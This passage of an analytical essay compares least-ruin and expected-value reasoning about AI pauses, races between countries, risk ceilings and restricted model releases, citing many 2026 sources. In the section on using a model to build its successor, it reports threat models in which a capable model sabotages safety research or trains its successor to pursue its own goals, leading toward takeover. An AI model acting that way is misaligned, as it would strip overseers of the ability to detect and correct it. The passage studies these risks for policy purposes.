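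They think the danger is severe, but they also argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify the halt. In the table, whether a 10% risk justifies waiting depends on what one values. It justifies a 23-year wait if the goal is humanity's survival, but no wait if the goal is to maximise existing people's life-years. They support their claim by noting that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a nuclear plant offers no benefit comparable to centuries of extra life. A person who doubts that AI would bring such benefits, or who cares about future generations, can still accept that a 10% risk justifies the halt.

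Scher and colleagues would have leaders compare the risks and benefits of different lengths of pause rather than apply an absolute prohibition. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill from Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026, would ban superintelligence outright and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules and a review process. It defines superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Because the bill forbids developing such systems as well as deploying them, it would also rule out Bostrom's plan to build one and pause before releasing it.

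Supporters of the bill reason in different ways. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". This is an argument from values, since the researcher rejects the gamble without claiming that the odds are bad. A Google DeepMind engineer instead calls existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" on the current path. If the risk is above 50%, even someone who counts only people alive today would usually want to wait, provided that research was making reasonable progress. The engineer supports a ban "for the foreseeable future", which is weaker than a permanent one.

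Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", which is a claim about *s*, the rate of safety progress.

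In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A rough calculation suggests that fear of a rival's lead matters more than the benefits of AI in explaining his opposition to a pause. Scher and colleagues cite his estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Suppose we treat this as the chance of extinction from a launch today, which it is not, and assume that research halves the risk in about a year and a half. Counting only existing people's life-years would then justify waiting between 1.5 and 3.4 years. The calculation already includes the benefits of AI, so they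 do not explain his opposition to a pause of this length.

Anthropic's own delay is much shorter. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and will postpone it further if necessary. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

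In the worked example, launching six weeks later would lower the total risk by about 0.2 percentage points and would not reduce existing people's life expectancy, so hardly anyone's values would give them a reason to oppose it. It is less clear whether the delay has much effect. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asks whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replies that if the pause were a sham, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

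*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates from its model that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Waiting periods would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. With Amodei's proposed legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days, it would come about two months later.

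The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, the group would want the work to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explicitly aims to minimise existential risk, which is close to the least-ruin rule. Amodei gives more weight to AI's benefits, but he too wants the risk to be "very small". They disagree mainly about how long it would take to make the risk that small. Lifland expects it to take many years, and doubts that a year or two would be enough even with help from AI systems.

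To reduce a 20% risk to 1%, research would have to cut it by 78% a year over two years, or by 26% a year over ten. Nobody can yet measure which rate is closer to the real one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution will make the risk acceptable. The objection is fair, although the opposite view also rests largely on judgement.

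### How long a pause can last

People who agree on how long a pause should last may still be unable to make it last that long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another developer reached the same point. Only a worldwide agreement could last for decades.

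Even that would become harder to enforce over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need 10²² in just over four years, and the treaty requires no monitoring below that level. This is why they would restrict research as well as chips, though reluctantly.

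A July 2026 letter reported by Fortune (2026) warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Until they exist, companies and countries acting alone can choose only among short pauses, and both sets of values lead to nearly the same choice among those.

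## Does the choice to race turn on the disagreement?

If a government stops developing superintelligence while a rival carries on, it still faces the risk from the rival's system, which may be higher than the risk from its own would have been. A government that wants above all to avoid ruin can therefore have a reason to race.

The philosopher Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, illustrates this with two rival countries. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Under the least-ruin rule, your country races if the rival races, because 50% is lower than 60%, and goes slowly if the rival goes slowly, because 10% is lower than 50%.

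Maximising expected value leads to the same choice as avoiding ruin unless the possible futures differ a good deal in value. If the rival is going slowly, racing offers a 50% chance of a future that your country leads, and restraint offers a 90% chance of a shared one. Racing then has the higher expected value only if the future your country leads is worth more than 1.8 times the shared one.

The two methods can also disagree when the rival races. Suppose your system carries the 60% risk and the rival's carries 50%. Under the least-ruin rule, your country should yield. But racing has the higher expected value if your surviving future is worth more than 1.25 times theirs.

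| What the rival does | Extinction risk if you race and win | Extinction risk if you hold back | Least-ruin choice | Expected value favours racing if your future is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races with a riskier system | 50% | 60% | Race | More than 0.8 times theirs |
| Races with a safer system | 60% | 50% | Yield | More than 1.25 times theirs |
| Goes slowly | 50% | 10% | Go slowly | More than 1.8 times the shared future |

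Your chance of winning does not affect the first two rows, because racing and losing leaves you where yielding would have. This is only true if racing adds no danger of its own. If both countries end up building superintelligence, and either system could independently kill everyone, the total risk is 80%. Under the least-ruin rule, you would then hold back even if your rival raced. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race also makes war between great powers more likely.

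A prohibition rule that covers only a country's own actions forbids building the system in every row, even when not building it raises the total risk from 50% to 60%. Carlsmith mentions this as one reason for dropping out of a race, since a country might refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will do it anyway.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it this way. But the countries in that model care only about how capable their AI is compared with the rival's, so the danger of a catastrophe cannot affect their choice.

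If each country in Carlsmith's example thinks its own system is safer, each should race only if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and a country can start a race by assuming its rival will race.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates where one game turns into the other. Let winning be worth *W*, catastrophe −*D*, and a world where nobody builds superintelligence 0. Building it while the rival holds back is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a country cannot lose to a rival that is holding back.

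This threshold is the break-even risk in different notation. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the gain ratio *R* is 1.11. Jones's planner with a γ of 2 would accept a risk of up to 7% for infinite wealth, so is in a stag hunt at any higher risk. Someone who accepts Bostrom's 97% figure for existing people is in a prisoner's dilemma at almost any risk. The least-ruin rule recommends building while the rival holds back only if holding back is riskier.

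Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from 50% to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger.

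When the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating adds (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) to your payoff and subtracts *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20%, the gain is 24. Both countries then accelerate if *c* is below 24, but mutual restraint is stable if *c* is above 24, so a large enough shared danger supports cooperation.

Restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI approaches. In a version with repeated rounds, staying at the baseline can bring extra benefits while AGI is still some way off. If *c* is 10, those benefits need to be worth only about 1.6 a round to sustain restraint when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but 14 a round when the chance is 50%.

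Both countries in this model see the same dangers. Carlsmith points out that a government which doesn't believe in the risk may race no matter what its rival does, and may not even want a mutual slowdown.

### How a shared catastrophe cancels out

In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model, mutual acceleration is also stable, however large *c* is, because once the rival accelerates, your country incurs *c* whatever it does. Tan models this situation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (May 2026 draft), where two countries are close to deploying AGI and each must decide whether to go first.

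Let π be the chance that the system is safe, *V* the prize for the winner, *I* the cost of deployment, and *D* the loss that each country suffers in a catastrophe. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

- going first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- following: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines because the follower suffers as much as the leader. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves π*V* − *I*. Going first is therefore better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, regardless of the size of *D*.

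Suppose that π is 80%, *V* is 5, *I* is 1 and *D* is 20. Going first has an expected payoff of −1, so a country with no rival would not deploy the system. But following has an expected payoff of −4, so each country tries to go first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 1.25 to 6.25. Raising *D* to 100 extends the upper end to 26.25, because it makes more deployments bad on balance without making any less tempting.

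Both the least-ruin rule and expected value maximisation favour racing. The risk of ruin is 20% whether a country leads or follows, so the two options tie under the least-ruin rule, and the prize breaks the tie.

The result depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the loser received half the prize, neither country would gain by going first. It also depends on a race already being under way. If the rival would wait too, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −4, and the country would choose it. Tan uses this second condition to explain the contrast with Abraham and colleagues, whose countries choose before the race begins. The two models therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The practical question is whether the United States and China can still influence each other's decision to race.

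The comparison also assumes that the system is equally safe whoever deploys it, and that letting the other country go first gives no extra time for research. This assumption deserves more attention than Tan gives it. Suppose that waiting for the rival to deploy raised the chance of safety from 80% to 85%. In the example, going first would then be better only if *D* were below 60, so a large enough catastrophe would deter the country after all.

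The cancellation also fails if a country thinks its own system is safer. That belief strengthens the case for going first by *D* times the difference in safety, an amount Tan calls the "saviour premium". With a *D* of 20 and a difference of ten percentage points, the premium is 2. People who fear catastrophe most then have the strongest reason to race. If both countries reason this way, at least one is wrong about whose system is safer.

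Tan proposes either making the leader post a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed an uncertified system, or sharing the prize with the loser. In the example, fully correcting the incentive would take a deposit of 40, which is eight times the prize, or giving the loser 44% of the prize. Tan concedes that no country or company could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller one would still help. A limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, even if it convinced everyone that *D* was larger.

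### How long an agreement can last

A country with a lead can pause for a while without an agreement, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a similar strategy for companies, in which the leader gets a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then waits until the research or its rival catches up.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Most of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops.

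In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If the leader alone adopts a monthly risk ceiling instead, the danger from its own systems falls, but the global risk rises to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most when its systems are already very capable, and the less careful follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

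A joint pause of 36 months reduces the risk to 2.3%. But all these figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other country's system. Without that assumption, the risk with a 24-month joint pause rises from 7% to 79%.

The main result is about how long a joint pause can hold. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so the longer a country waits before secretly resuming development, the faster it can catch up. This leaves the other country less time to discover the breach and respond.

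| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | No |

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds and 1 for an open race. A country gains nothing by attempting a secret advance if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32%. As the available time shrinks, countries must monitor more intensively to keep that chance at 32%. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. In the main example, the cost of monitoring reaches this limit after 18.9 months.

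Verified safety research at the same level in both countries would extend the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8. Doubling the cost would prevent an agreement from the start. Giving the follower as much computing power as the leader would also prevent one, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the mechanism is more credible than the timings.

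Deterrence also requires a believable threat to restart, and the two methods differ on whether to carry it out. In Gan's game, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if one country advances and 40% if both do, so a government that followed the least-ruin rule would not restart after catching its rival cheating. A rival that knew this could break the agreement without fear of a race. A government that maximised expected value would restart, because an open race is worth 1 to it and waiting only 0.6.

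Even that government becomes unwilling to race if the danger is great enough. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80% risk for a race, the leader at first prefers waiting to restarting, and an agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A government determined to avoid ruin would need a penalty other than racing, such as trade sanctions.

Carlsmith raises a practical difficulty with ending a pause safely. International inspectors would need a country's technical secrets to judge whether its next system was safe, and some might pass those secrets to a rival. Carlsmith still thinks an agreement to limit computing power could work for at least a few years.

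### Is a rival's victory a form of ruin?

So far, only extinction has counted as ruin. Many people who want democracies to win the race also fear that an authoritarian victory would be permanent. If permanent authoritarian domination also counts as ruin, and they are right that it would follow, the least-ruin rule switches from yielding to racing. In the example where your system carries a 60% risk of extinction and an authoritarian rival's carries 50%, yielding is certain to lead to ruin, through either extinction or permanent domination.

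The switch does not require certainty that a surviving rival would impose permanent and terrible rule. If the chance of this is *t*, yielding carries a total risk of 50% + (50% × *t*), which exceeds 60% once *t* is above 20%.

The table compares three ways of classifying the rival's victory. Each gives that victory an illustrative value, on a scale where your own victory is worth 1. The columns for a racing rival use the 60% and 50% risks. The columns for a slow rival use Carlsmith's original figures and assume that each country is equally likely to end up dominant after mutual restraint.

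| A rival's victory is | Value | Rival races: least ruin | Rival races: expected value | Rival goes slowly: least ruin | Rival goes slowly: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ruin | 0 | Race | Race | Race | Race |
| Bad but reversible | 0.9 | Yield | Yield | Go slowly | Go slowly |
| Permanent but less valuable | 0.5 | Yield | Race | Go slowly | Go slowly |

The two methods disagree in only one case, but reclassifying defeat by the rival from reversible to ruin reverses the advice in every column. This change also makes the threat to restart in Gan's game believable, because a government that minimises the risk of ruin would prefer a race with a 70% total risk of extinction or defeat to certain defeat.

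Carlsmith takes the possibility of permanent authoritarianism seriously and thinks people who discuss AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint might make it more likely. Superintelligence could give one country lasting military and economic dominance.

Others doubt that a rival's victory would be so final. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race* suggests that China might gain most by automating its industry, which looks less decisive and permanent than a takeover by superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a "safe loss" as one possible outcome, in which the rival wins but the losing country remains safe. Such a loss is more plausible if the rival leads in factories than if it has sole control of a superintelligence.

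Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives a reason to expect a milder future even if the victory is permanent. It argues that China's leader, Xi Jinping, put Uighurs in camps because he feared revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled superintelligence. But rulers also persecute people for ideological reasons, and a ruler nobody could remove would have little need to correct mistakes.

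*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* considers a future run by the Chinese Communist Party. Such a future might provide reasonable welfare for most beings but miss the much greater value that continued moral progress and liberal institutions could bring. On this view, the loss could be enormous even if no one lived in misery. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would count such a loss as ruin if it were permanent and drastic enough, so people who agree about what the future would be like might still disagree about whether it counts as ruin.

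Each side can make the same argument about the other, and when both governments count the other's victory as ruin, this can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both systems carry a 50% risk of extinction. If both governments go slowly, each faces a 55% risk of ruin, made up of a 10% chance of extinction and a 45% chance of domination. A government that races alone faces a 50% risk, so both race, and each ends up with a 75% risk.

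Winning may not protect democracy either. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would itself undermine liberal democracy, for instance in the United States. If winning had a 10% chance of leading to permanent authoritarianism, the total risk from racing and winning with the 60% system would be 64%. The least-ruin rule would then favour racing only if the chance of the rival imposing permanent authoritarianism exceeded 28%, rather than 20%.

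## Does the choice to train or release a particular model turn on the disagreement?

Even in a race, companies make many smaller decisions, such as whether to train the next model, who may use it and whether to let anyone copy it. For most of these, the worst plausible outcome is far less serious than ruin. A faulty customer-service chatbot might lose a company money, but the company can switch it off. If no option carries a real risk of ruin, the options tie under the least-ruin rule, and the choice depends on ordinary costs and benefits, which someone maximising expected value would weigh too.

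This sorting works only if people may treat tiny risks as zero. As with the Large Hadron Collider, a strict least-ruin rule would let a one-in-a-trillion difference in the risk of ruin decide every release. A risk ceiling avoids this problem, and it can vary with the type of harm. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about such limits in 2024, and most of those who answered wanted different thresholds for different harms.

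| Decision | Can the company undo it? | Worst plausible harm | Can the two methods conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give selected organisations access to a hosted model | Mostly | Serious cyberattacks | Hardly |
| Publish a model that could help fraudsters | No | Lasting but bounded losses | Hardly |
| Publish a model that could help someone start a pandemic | No | Possibly extinction | Yes |
| Use a model to build its successor | Only if people notice a fault in time | Permanent loss of control | Yes |

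### A release that the company can withdraw

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that only a consortium of technology companies would get access, through Project Glasswing. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered the model to approved organisations. According to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the aim was to let the people who maintain critical software find and fix its flaws first.

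The software developer Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it had no plan to release this model generally. Anthropic wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs first, and it planned to refine them on a less risky model. Willison considered the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

Expected value can support a restricted release without any appeal to ruin. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a general release brings 10 units of benefit and a 12% chance of attacks that do 100 units of damage, for an expected value of −2. A restricted release brings 4 units of benefit and a 1% chance of the same attacks, for an expected value of 3. Once defenders have fixed the worst flaws, the chance of attacks after a general release falls to 3%, and its expected value rises to 7. The best plan is then to restrict the model first and release it widely later.

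Anthropic has since gone further and offered one model at two levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Fable 5.2, the general-use version, is the same underlying model with safeguards that limit its performance in risky areas. Vetted security teams and biologists can apply for the version with fewer limits.

Anthropic has also had to withdraw models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, and the models were unavailable by midnight or soon after. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

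Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique was narrow and would also work on rival models. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". A strict prohibition rule produces this deadlock when every option carries some risk. Someone maximising expected value would instead consider how much extra harm the technique makes possible, which is little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not check either side's view of the danger.

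Withdrawing a model stops new uses of it, but does not undo an attack that has already happened or recover a stolen copy. The AI Futures Project thinks American AI companies are far from able to keep out hackers working for a foreign state. A company's security therefore limits how far it can reverse a hosted release. Anthropic also restricts its Mythos models because they could help people make dangerous weapons, and a biological weapon could do far more permanent damage than a cyberattack.

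### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and train it further to remove its safeguards. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can stop distributing the weights but cannot delete other people's copies. Kahn quotes a cybersecurity researcher who observed that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the export of encryption in the 1990s, generally failed.

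Publishing a model's weights is irreversible but not necessarily ruinous. Suppose a model would be useful for ten years. Hosting it brings 1 unit of benefit a year, and publishing it brings 1.2 because people can adapt it freely. If the model turns out to be dangerous, it instead does 3 units of net harm a year either way. The developer would discover this after one year and could then switch off a hosted model, but published copies would go on doing harm for the full ten years. Publishing has the higher expected value if the chance of danger is below about 7%. Above that, hosting does, because the ability to withdraw the model outweighs the extra benefits of publishing.

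The two methods can conflict if the harm could include extinction. Suppose a model creates a 0.01% chance each year that its users cause a pandemic that kills everyone. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after a year, the total risk is 0.01%. If the developer publishes the weights and copies stay dangerous for 30 years, the total risk is about 0.3%. Under the least-ruin rule, hosting is better however much good people could do with open weights. Expected value favours publishing if doing so would make the whole future more than about 0.3% better, which would be a very large effect for one model.

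A monthly ceiling would miss most of this risk, because only about 0.3% of it falls in the month of publication. A regulator would have to count the risk over the model's whole life against the developer on the day the developer published the weights.

### Using a model to build its successor

A company can use a model to design the next one without releasing it to the public. The AI Futures Project warns that a sufficiently capable model could sabotage this research, or train its successor to pursue the older model's goals. Switching off the older model would then not solve the problem, though people could still correct it if they noticed before the successor became too powerful to shut down.

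A secret model can therefore be more dangerous than a public one. One of the project's proposals would make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for AI research. Outsiders would then usually have time to use the model and find faults before its developer relied on it for research.

Suppose that using the newest model carries a 0.5% risk of permanent loss of control, while using last year's model carries a 0.1% risk but delays advanced AI by a year. Minimising the risk of ruin means choosing the older model. Maximising expected value favours the newer one only if arriving a year sooner makes the future more than 0.4% better. On Bostrom's life-expectancy figures, a year's delay reduces existing people's expected life by about 2.4%, so expected value favours the newer model if only they count. If the future will last a billion years, a year's delay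 loses about a billionth of its value, and both methods favour the older model.

### How small risks add up

Small monthly risks add up. A company that runs a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe each month has about a 17% chance of causing one over 18 months. If three companies run the same risk independently, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in that time is about 42%.

Rozendal (2020), in *The problem of collective ruin*, applies the gambler's ruin to cases where several decision-makers could each cause an existential catastrophe. Each may accept a low risk because the action looks worthwhile locally, but a catastrophe caused by any one of them would be permanent for all. Rozendal compares this to a prisoner's dilemma or a tragedy of the commons, in which herders each add one more animal to a shared pasture until nothing is left to graze.

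Suppose holding back is riskless and has a value of 1, ruin has a value of 0, and advanced AI would make the future 30% better. If one company develops it at a 17% risk of ruin, the expected value is 0.83 × 1.3, or about 1.08, so going ahead beats holding back. If three companies each take an independent 17% risk, and the second and third add nothing to the benefits, the expected value is 0.83³ × 1.3, or about 0.74. Holding back is then better, even though each company's decision would have been reasonable if it had been the only one.

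The third company may still join, even though this raises the total risk from 30% to 42%, because it also cares about its own profits and influence. It gains if it expects joining to make the future at least 20% better for it, provided ruin is avoided. Everyone else bears most of the added risk and gets nothing in return.

Deciding one month at a time can cause similar trouble even when a single authority controls all three companies. At the start, a 30% gain does not justify a 42% risk, since the break-even risk is 23%. But the risk already survived no longer counts, so after a little over nine months the remaining risk has fallen to 23%, and the authority maximises expected value by finishing. A government that would refuse the whole programme should refuse it at the start, because the case for stopping gets weaker every month.

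Rozendal advises against any action that could raise existential risk unless obvious wider benefits outweigh that risk. This is stricter than what most companies do, but large enough benefits can still justify a risk.

### A ceiling of 1% a month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four ways for the US government to slow its AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. Another would reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. The nine-month rule for internal research is an alternative to these minimum shares. The most ambitious is a risk ceiling, for example 1% existential risk per company per month.

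Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the period ahead, and a company would comply if a weighted average of their estimates stayed within the ceiling. Any measure that lowered risk would help a company comply, including slower but safer designs. If a company caught a model trying to pass on its own goals, it could withdraw that model and fix the fault rather than just slow all development.

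The project derived its figure of 1% per company per month from the total risk it thought achievable. It supposed that at full speed, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. A good system of risk assessment might cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40% risk spread over 18 months and three companies is about 0.94% per company per month, which the project rounds to 1%. It stresses that these are example figures and that it is highly uncertain about them.

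The calculation is sensitive to the length of the period. If slowing down stretched it from 18 months to 30, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60%. Holding the total to 40% would then require a ceiling of 0.57%.

| Limit on total risk | Monthly ceiling for each of three companies over 18 months | Over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.94% | 0.57% |
| 10% | 0.19% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

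The AI Futures Project calls its own figure "enormously high". American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to 1 in a billion per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 an hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the AI catastrophe could kill or permanently disempower everyone. Aviation regulators also have long records of flights and component failures to work from. An assessor who estimates a 1% chance of AI takeover has no comparable records, and might struggle to distinguish 1% from 0.1% or 5%.

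A limit this high makes concessions to rivalry and cost. The project would tighten it if China regulated its own companies and relax it if China sped up, although neither change in China would make a given American system safer or more dangerous. A prohibition rule would forbid every month of the programme. The least-ruin rule could permit it only if every slower option would raise the total risk by letting a more dangerous rival take the lead.

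The ceiling raises the probability of survival from 25% to 60%, so it also has a higher expected value than full speed unless full speed leads to a future at least 2.4 times as good. Neither method shows that the remaining 40% risk is acceptable in itself. If holding back carried no risk, the future with AI would have to be 1.67 times as good as the future without it to justify a 40% risk, and Jones's planner with a γ of 2 would refuse that risk even for infinite wealth.

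### Can a ceiling and a deadline both hold?

A government that adopts a risk ceiling to limit danger also has to limit how long it delays development, or it loses its lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government can guarantee both limits. The answer depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured.

In the model, the hazard at any moment is

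(*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the state risk of operating the current model for a month, *k* is the transition risk of each step to a stronger model, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. Slowing down prolongs exposure to the state risk and does not by itself reduce the transition risk, so it helps only if people use the time to learn more about safety.

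Gan builds a scenario from the AI Futures Project's figures. The ceiling on the hazard is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and no stage of development may arrive more than a year late. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the combined ceiling, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. Researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times to meet the ceiling. If safety research is as productive as the project's estimates imply, this would take at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to it.

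The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the estimates imply, the company cannot keep both promises under any schedule, because 17.2 months is 57% of 30.

One workable plan is to spend the first year on safety alone and then develop AI on the original schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so keeping to the schedule takes an eighth of the available computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The plan fulfils both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as the estimates imply. Even at that minimum, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

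The 8% depends on early safety knowledge still working on later models. If half of it became useless as models improved, this plan would need research to be more productive than the estimates imply. The monthly ceiling guarantees much less, because a company that ran the maximum permitted risk for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe. A limit on total risk would protect people more directly.

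Gan reports lost services and risk separately, but combining them shows that the choice of method matters little here. At the estimated productivity, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss gives up 4.1% of five-year services and leaves an 8% risk, while the plan that gives up 13% leaves a 2% risk. The least-ruin rule selects the safer plan. Maximising expected value does too if the whole future is worth more than about one and a half times the first five years of AI services, which nearly everyone would accept.

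The methods can give different advice if safety research is less productive than estimated. At half the estimated productivity, a company that slowed just enough to stay under the ceiling would fall 25 months behind schedule, and at a quarter it would fall 52 months behind. The government would then have to break one of its promises. Someone who feared AI more than a rival's victory would extend the deadline, while someone who thought the rival's system was even more dangerous might raise the ceiling. Fixed shares of computing power would avoid the extra delay, but Gan finds that they would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points compared with full speed if safety research achieved nothing.

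### Speed limits for companies that don't bear the harm

A regulator can also cap how far a company may scale up its technology in a given period. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a cap that changes as evidence arrives. In its model, people learn about a technology both by using more of it and by waiting, and nobody can reverse an expansion. The company may know more than the regulator, but it either cares less than society does about harm to others or gains more from success.

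Suppose an expansion is worth 1 to society if the technology is safe and −10 if it is dangerous. Society should allow it only if the chance of danger is below 9%. A company that gets the whole benefit but bears a tenth of the harm would expand at any chance below 50%. If the chance is between 9% and 50%, the company would therefore expand when society should not allow it.

The regulator's best response is to work out how fast it would expand the technology if the choice were its own, given what it knows, and to set that as the limit. This stops the company from going faster. If the company chooses to go slower, it probably has bad news or expects some, and anything alarming enough to slow a company that bears so little of the harm is a good reason for society to slow down too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other rule guarantees society a better result across all the ways the company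 might learn or benefit. They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

The regulator in the model maximises expected value, so the argument for a hard limit does not depend on a special aversion to ruin. It assumes that the company is at least as willing to gamble as society, and it leaves out foreign rivals. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not calculate how fast AI companies should go. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because people have learned a great deal from stronger models without significant harm. That record is only weak evidence about much more capable models.

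### What expected value supports in a ceiling

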